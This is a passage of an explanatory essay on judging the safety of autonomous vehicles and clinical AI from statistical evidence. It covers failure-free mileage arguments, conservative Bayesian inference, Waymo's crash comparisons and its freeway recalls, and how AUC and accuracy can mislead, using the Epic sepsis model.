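When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a failure has an even chance of driving another 275 million without one, and a 99% chance of driving another 2.75 million. A good record therefore supports a confident prediction only for a much shorter distance than the record covers. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses a related idea to decide how far a company may extend the use of a new system.

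The lowest failure rate that can be demonstrated depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Engineers sometimes cite the 1993 paper as if it had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers have lowered the limit by making very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are right.

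Littlewood and Strigini were also answering two groups of critics. Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Others accepted that nobody could prove such low rates, and so wanted to certify aircraft software on good development practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any dispute over which practices to require is about which of them lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probabilities. Their reply seems right to the extent that both groups want fewer accidents, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. As they complain, hardly anyone records how often software built by a recommended method later fails.

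### Using evidence from before the test

A test can be shorter if there are already good reasons to trust the system, though Littlewood and Strigini warned that those reasons would have to be very strong. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude that a system's median time to failure is a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test starts.

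Bayesian statistics can take such reasons into account. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before seeing the record, then uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the rates that make the observed record more likely. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody has enough evidence to justify in every detail.

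Conservative Bayesian inference requires only statements that the assessor can defend. In the main example of Zhao and colleagues, a company aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the company has reached this goal. The assessor also accepts that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

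Infinitely many priors agree with these statements. The method searches them for the one that leaves the least confidence in the car once the road results are in. If nobody has died, this prior puts the whole 90% at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above p, the limit that the company wants to prove, because among unsafe cars those are the likeliest to produce a clean record. The assessor then only has to compare two kinds of car, and with θ for the prior confidence,

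confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The sum is easier in odds. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car has met its goal, while 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Clean miles multiply the odds by roughly e raised to the power n(p − ε), so the number of miles is

n ≈ ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (p − ε) ≈ 69 million.

That is a quarter of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. With a weaker prior the test gets longer:

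| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The 10% and 90% rows are Zhao and colleagues' examples, and the other two follow from the same formula. An assessor who gives the car a 50% chance of having met its goal needs almost exactly the classical mileage. One who is already 95% sure needs no driving, so the conclusion depends entirely on whether that prior is justified.

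Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, if it uses no machine learning and engineers can check it by conventional means. They say the problem of how to support a strong enough prior is unsolved. A developer's past successes are unlikely to be enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes to reach 90%. In this example, a success would be a driving system known to be 100 times safer than people, and no company has one.

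The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal ε, however long the test. A death during the test greatly increases the mileage needed. With the 90% prior, a company that wants to prove a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies and 3.88 billion if one person does. The increase occurs because the death changes which prior is most pessimistic. Under the new prior, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, so the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

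### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the most cautious answer for the evidence an assessor puts into it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad examine whether this caution makes up for missing detail in the evidence. They consider a monitor inside a driverless car, a program that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed.

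In the main example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails no more than 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in some looser limit. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log records types of failure. If it fails once after about 900 billion decisions without a failure, confidence drops, and an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more decisions without a failure to get back to 95%. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure calculates about a thousandth of that number.

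The calculation for the detailed log assumes that neither kind of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. If the assessor can defend such a minimum only for the two kinds combined, no amount of clean operation after a failure restores confidence under the detailed log. A pessimist could then suppose that any monitor good enough to meet the limit makes only one kind of mistake, such as unnecessary interventions, so a single missed danger would prove that the monitor is not good enough. The coarse log doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, so the assessor cannot draw that conclusion, and the result is more reassuring even though the log contains less information.

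The remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result. With two unexplained failures, for instance, the assessor would calculate it for two missed dangers, for two unnecessary interventions, and for one of each.

Salako and Muhammad's figures are worst cases, based on illustrative numbers rather than the accident rates of real vehicles. The infinite gap disappears once there is evidence that both kinds of failure occur at some minimum rate. Published tests of pedestrian detectors provide some, since even very good detectors miss people and report people who are not there. The thousandfold gap remains, and the simplest protection against it is to record which kind of failure occurred. This can be difficult, because when a monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to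 tell whether the braking was necessary.

### Constant rates and independent miles

All these formulas assume that miles are independent trials with the same chance of failure, but p depends on the operational profile, and so does the human rate. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every US road and every kind of vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times as high. Kalra and Paddock chose this rate for cars that can drive anywhere. A self-driving taxi that serves only a few cities needs a benchmark from the same streets.

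Miles driven in similar conditions also provide overlapping evidence, although the formula counts each mile separately. If a fault appears only on icy roads, a fleet could drive 50 million miles through a mild winter without once testing for it, and another 50 million miles in the same winter would add very little evidence.

Salako and Muhammad tested how much the independence assumption matters by letting the outcome of each decision depend on the one before it, so that successes and failures could cluster. As decisions without failures accumulated, the most cautious confidence rose at first, as expected, but later fell and in the long run went to zero. It fell because, when conditions persist, an unreliable system can also go a very long time without failing if it has not yet left the easy conditions. The simple formula stayed close to the more careful one for longer when the assessor was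 more certain at the start of both the monitor and the independence assumption.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports a similar result, with examples from nuclear power and driverless cars. Unless an assessor has enough confidence before operational testing begins, even favourable results will eventually reduce it. In some scenarios, a system with no failures justified less confidence than one with a few, presumably because a failure shows that the test was not one long easy stretch. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which assuming independence was cautious enough, so the simple formula is not always too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on scenario tests, also treat the formula as a useful approximation. It is most trustworthy when a company spreads its miles over many places and seasons.

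### Software updates

The formulas also assume that the software stays the same. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles restarts from zero after every update. Waymo's total of 200 million driverless miles is therefore hard to interpret, because it combines the records of many versions. A fleet of 3,000 taxis driving nonstop would take five months to cover 275 million miles, so a company with such a fleet that updates its driving software more often than that will never complete the test for any single version.

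Most updates presumably improve the software, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. In some large systems, reliability stopped improving after a long history of repairs because each new repair was about as likely to reduce it as to increase it. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair.

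Reliability growth models account for updates by following the trend across versions. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues applied several to 51 months of Waymo's test records, which contained 528 disengagements, occasions when control passed from the software to the human driver. The models' predictions differed until the researchers corrected each model for its past errors. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was then 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts can help a company plan its tests, but they cannot establish that the current version is safe, since an update could greatly increase the failure rate and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure.

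Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful, though, if the change was small or clearly for the better. The simplest case is a change of conditions with the same software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, imagine a car that has driven through the winter and now faces the summer, when difficult scenarios make up 9% of its driving instead of 14%. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can claim 84.4% confidence without using the winter record. Adding a record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, but about 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would have done the same.

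More winter driving would not necessarily help. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes earlier calculations, based on the same kind of assumption, in which a growing clean record for an old version first raised confidence in the new one and then lowered it. Being 90% confident that the new version is no worse leaves a 10% chance that it is worse. A pessimist can assign that 10% to the cases that lower confidence most, where the old version was extremely safe and the new one is not. A very long clean record for the old version makes those cases more likely. The 2026 example stops at 1,000 winter scenarios, so it does not rule out a similar fall in confidence after that.

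The 2022 paper avoids the fall by making a stronger assumption, that however safe the old version was, the new one is probably no worse. Engineers can sometimes justify this assumption from the design. If an update only adds an independent monitor that can stop the car, and the monitor works as intended, the old version would also have failed dangerously in every situation where the new one does. Some doubt remains because the engineers may have made a mistake in the design or the analysis.

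Under this assumption, a long clean record for the old version always helps, but only up to a limit. Even an unlimited record lets the assessor start with confidence of at most φ in the new version, where φ is the probability that the update did no harm. The calculation then proceeds as before. For example, an assessor might have only 10% confidence in the new version on its own merits but be 90% sure that the update did no harm. To show with 95% confidence that the new version matches the human death rate, this assessor would need 476 million clean miles from it without the old version's record, and 69 million with that record.

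Many updates do not qualify. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of changes that improve a car's performance but not necessarily its safety. Retraining the network that recognises pedestrians is also a doubtful case, because the new network may fail in situations the old one handled, and engineers cannot rule this out by inspecting the design.

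## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's first calculation required to assess deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare Waymo's injury rate with human drivers' fairly precisely over this distance. Waymo's Safety Impact page compares the results, announced on 24 September 2026, with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences on that page.

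| Crashes with | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

If the estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction in injury crashes is between about 79% and 85% at 95% confidence, based on 183 crashes. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is less certain because it is based on three events, and the same calculation gives a range of 85% to 99%.

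The reduction in injuries has been stable. In 2024, when the comparison covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The comparison now covers 38 times as many miles.

The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is much larger for some kinds of crash than for others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but Waymo's page does not show how often the taxi hit the car in front and how often another driver hit the taxi.

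### How a human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers calculate a crash rate for human drivers by dividing the crashes in police records by official estimates of the miles people drive. They include only passenger vehicles in the counties where the taxis operate. Several choices in this calculation can change the result considerably.

First, the benchmark leaves out freeways because Waymo's cars have driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. The 82% figure therefore applies only to ordinary streets.

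The choice of city matters even more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's San Francisco taxis therefore have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers, but only 66% fewer than Phoenix drivers. Waymo also weights the benchmark by neighbourhood, since its taxis do much of their driving in dense areas where people crash more. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark would be too strict for a taxi fleet that works more at night than ordinary drivers do.

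The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate across all its cities would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction is a national average, and Waymo concedes that reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo does not correct its airbag and serious-injury benchmarks for unreported crashes, so those two comparisons probably understate the taxis' advantage a little.

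Companies and police also count different things as crashes. A 2021 federal order requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes to NHTSA, including many that no human driver would report to the police. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Comparing all these reports with police records would make the taxis look far worse than they are, which is one reason to compare only crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags.

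A subtler mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash involving two vehicles. When a driverless taxi collides with a private car, the taxi company counts only its own vehicle. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An analyst who used the lower figure as the benchmark for a taxi fleet would understate human drivers' crash rate by 44%.

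### The Insurance Institute study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, described its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo and other operators had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, and also incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash occurred.

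That left 736 crashes. The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag opened, for example, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% met this standard. Of these, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and in 64 of the 89 the car was driving without a human supervisor.

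Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so the 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles. According to the study, this is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. Allowing only for chance, the margin-of-error formula in the previous section gives a range of roughly 60% to 76% for the true reduction.

The researchers may also have misjudged which crashes people would report, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, the taxis would have had about 200 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to overlook 136, more than twice as many as they found.

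The results vary much more between cities than those on Waymo's page:

| City | IIHS: crashes people would report, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |
| All cities studied | −68% | −82% |

The two columns cover different crashes and periods. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS researchers found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. Most of the gap between 68% and 82% therefore seems to come from minor crashes.

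The small reduction in San Francisco is harder to explain, but Streetsblog (2026) suggests it may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If police record few minor collisions in a city, human drivers look safer than they are, while the taxi company still reports nearly every collision. In Austin, Waymo had only begun limited operation in 2024, and IIHS warns that the sample was small. Chance could easily have produced the 4% increase there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers.

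IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily supplied its driverless mileage. The study found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, ten for Zoox and ten for all other companies together. Without mileage, a low count could mean either that the cars were safe or that they hardly drove. IIHS concluded that the federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

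*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between operators and human drivers, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. If one type makes up a smaller share of an operator's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the operator avoids that type better than it avoids others. The method works for every company that files reports, but it cannot distinguish a company that crashes rarely from one that crashes often if both have the same mix of crashes.

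### Objections and replies

One objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog called the human bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its taxis on real traffic. To calculate a separate crash rate for sober and attentive drivers, it would need to know how many miles they drive, and no public source records this. Waymo does compare its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulations.

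If a driverless taxi ride replaces a trip by an average driver, the average driver is the right comparison for public health. That comparison is less relevant to a careful driver deciding whether to take a taxi, or to a regulator deciding whether a known fault is acceptable.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, but a partial check using insurance claims suggests that this explains little of their better safety record. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, they had 86% and 90% fewer.

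Claims data also have the advantage of including collisions that nobody reported to the police. Because the study used claims for damage to other people, its data reflect who was liable, whereas Waymo's crash counts include crashes regardless of fault. But Waymo took part in the study, which covers less than a tenth of the miles its taxis have now driven. Independent researchers could address several of the objections to the crash data if they had access to more recent claims from every operator.

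Crashes in which an airbag opened fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. A Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, so this is the best answer to critics who point out that taxis often drive empty, leaving fewer people to be hurt.

Waymo's crash rate leaves out crashes that its cars may help to cause without being hit. A crash counts if another car runs into a taxi that has stopped suddenly, but not if two other drivers collide while swerving round the taxi. Police data leave out untouched vehicles in the same way, so the comparison with human drivers is consistent, but neither set of data measures this kind of harm. If driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, the crash rate will understate their effect on other traffic.

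Waymo also supplies the mileage used to calculate all these rates, including the one in the IIHS study. It reports its crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate inconsistencies, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Errors in the analysis are therefore easy to find, but outsiders can't check the mileage as directly.

The totals combine many versions of the software, but more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so the average mostly reflects fairly recent versions. Waymo relies on a separate review to decide whether each new release is ready.

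### Deaths

Waymo's page counts fatal crashes together with those that caused serious injuries. It lists three such crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, so at most three crashes in the comparison were fatal, apart from any for which Waymo could not obtain the police report. The page includes no findings of fault. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths.

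Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would be barely enough to support the claim that the taxis are no more deadly than the national average. If there were a single death, that mileage would not be enough to settle the question. The national average is also a doubtful benchmark for city taxis.

If Waymo's cars had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, in line with their reduction in injury crashes, they would still have only a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. In a longer test of about 578 million miles, the fleet could have up to two deaths and still show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human one. With a death rate 80% lower than the human one, it would have an 87% chance of passing that test. At its pace in early 2026, about 100 million miles in six months, Waymo would reach that distance within two years, though its software would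 change many times along the way.

Until then, the evidence for fewer deaths is indirect. Serious injuries have fallen sharply, and Waymo's cars avoid speeding and drunk driving, two of the main causes of fatal crashes. In a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence makes a lower death rate likely, but a rare fatal fault could exist without appearing in any of these figures.

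### The freeway closures

Waymo also argues on its page that its cars' crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers if there were many difficult situations that people can handle and its cars cannot. During 2026, its cars repeatedly failed in one such situation while their average crash rate stayed very low.

On 11 April, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight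 to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. For a fleet like this, a recall means a formal notice to the regulator and a software update. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it seemed to be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

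The problem came back in the autumn, when taxis entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to the recall documents cited in Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three entries that California cited to 5 November, which would place them among the first eight.

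Waymo completed another update on 6 November for a different fault. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that this fault concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In one case, a taxi followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and then had a collision. The entries on 9 November show that the June remedy had not solved the problem of closed lanes, but they are therefore not evidence that the 6 November update failed.

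California then banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November by changing the company's permit. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets after the ban. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for hand signals. It had no software fix for the closed lanes by the end of the month, so the temporary remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

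The filings give different numbers of vehicles because they cover different groups. The June recall applied to 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, the ones that could use freeways without a driver. According to Rivers, the November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles of the fifth and sixth generations, apparently the whole fleet, so the difference of 617 is not simply the number of cars Waymo added in between. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that also gave 3,871 for November, probably repeating the June figure.

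Together, the two recall accounts describe 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, and driving through a work zone without hitting anything does not raise a crash rate. Even injuries would hardly have changed the average, although they would have meant a much higher risk for the people working in those zones. If all 24 entries had injured someone and had counted in Waymo's comparison, its total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 207, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 80%.

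The entries also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 on just three days. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads a closure's layout, the next is likely to misread it too, whereas a second human driver may well read it correctly. The June filing lists the estimated share of recalled systems with the defect as 100%. The confidence intervals for the crash rates assume that crashes are independent, so they would be too narrow if crashes clustered in this way.

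An analyst would measure the fault rate by dividing the number of wrongful entries by the number of closures the cars met. The filings give only the number of entries, so they don't show whether the June update made entries much rarer per closure or made little difference.

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how its taxis would stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights went out. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of the cars to find out whether the update had failed, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

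## What accuracy scores measure and what they leave out

Crash rates measure harm, but a company can collect them only once its cars are on the road. The usual evidence for a medical alarm, or for one part of a car's software, is an accuracy score. Testers run the system on cases whose answers they already know and count how often it is right.

### One alarm and 10,000 patients

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have sepsis. An alarm sounds for 90 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) is 90%. It stays silent for 8,910 of the 9,900 patients without sepsis, so its specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly rules out) is also 90%.

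| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Alarm stays silent | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of patients the alarm is right about, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. An alarm that never sounds would be 99% accurate, because it would be right about all 9,900 patients without sepsis, but it would be useless because it would miss all 100 patients who have it.

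A nurse who answers the alarm cares more about its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. This is 90 ÷ 1,080, or 8.3%, so the nurse finds sepsis about one time in 12. If π is the share of patients who are ill,

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π ÷ [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

On a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis instead of 1%, the same alarm would be right half the time.

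Two alarms can also make the same number of errors but do very different amounts of harm. A second alarm that missed 50 septic patients and raised 950 false alarms would make 1,000 errors, like the first, and would also be 90% accurate. But it would miss 40 more people with a condition that can kill them and cause 40 fewer unnecessary checks.

To choose between alarms, a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each extra case caught. Compared with having no alarm, the first alarm catches 90 more cases but raises 990 false alarms, or 11 for each case caught. It is worth having only if missing a case does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when each false alarm is considered alone, but harder if there are so many that nurses stop responding.

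### Area under the curve and calibration

Most alarms calculate a risk score, and the hospital chooses the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

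Suppose two patients with sepsis score 70 and 30, and three patients without it score 40, 20 and 10. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis with a patient without it. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The AUC doesn't depend on how common the illness is, so a hospital cannot use it alone to work out how many of its alarms will be false. The 2025 review *Transforming sepsis management* therefore calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold that staff will use. Salako and Muhammad also note that the AUC can mislead when one outcome is much rarer than the other, as danger is in ordinary driving.

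The AUC does not measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk turn out to be ill. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order, but it could make the calibration much worse. Epic's sepsis score looks like a percentage, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong and colleagues report that a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at the University of Michigan, while the threshold that caught the same share at Emory Healthcare was 37, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn the scale.

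### What counts as one prediction

The accuracy of a car's vision software on single images is a poor guide to how it will perform over a whole drive. Suppose the software takes ten images a second and detects a pedestrian in 99% of them. A pedestrian who is in view for three seconds appears in 30 images. If the misses are scattered, the software occasionally misses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second, and the rest of the system can probably bridge that gap. If it misses one pedestrian in 100 in all 30 images and detects everyone else, the score is still 99%, but the car may drive into that person.

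False detections add up as well. At ten images a second, one false detection in every 10,000 images means 3.6 an hour, and each could make the car brake unnecessarily. The score also gives a pedestrian on the far pavement the same weight as one in the car's path. Salako and Muhammad avoid part of the problem by counting each decision of a car's safety monitor as one case, instead of each camera image.

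The sepsis alarm has the same difficulty, because it scores each patient repeatedly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The first method uses one score per stay, which is the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The second method compares the alarm's score at each hour with whether sepsis began within the next eight hours.

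| | One score per stay | Hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method is too generous because it ignores false alarms that a septic patient set off earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also go home much sooner, typically after about five hours, so they have less time to set off a false alarm. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, but they depend on the researchers' choice of an eight-hour window.

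Other hospitals got better results when they assessed predictions one at a time. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Those hospitals, unlike the Boston hospitals, had trained the model on their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay, which kept the model from scoring higher just because most sepsis begins soon after arrival.

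Hospitals often silence repeat alarms for several hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. If a patient had a false alarm and later developed sepsis, the correct alarm could be silenced.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on nearly 28,000 patients at the University of Michigan. *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures, and that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients. Alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model, which caught a third, did a little less than twice as well as chance.

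Like the sepsis model, other Epic models have performed worse than expected. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests of five Epic models, including ones that predict readmission and missed appointments. It found lower and far more variable AUCs than Epic had reported.

Epic brought out the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the alarm caught 60% of cases:

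| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. In the last row, every score above the threshold counts as an alert.

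The second version is clearly better. On the same patients, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, are fairly close to the independent ones.

The 60% sensitivity is too high, however. The model needs a blood count before it can give a reliable score in the first hour, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If they count as missed, the alarm caught only 42% of septic patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

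It is less certain how much the new model still depends on signs that staff are already worried. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). The AUC barely fell, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no fall in the AUC when they used only scores from before the antibiotics or cultures, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test.

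### New hospitals and shortcuts

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it is later used on. It can happen even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a period that ended 11 months later. The two periods overlapped, so time is only one possible cause.

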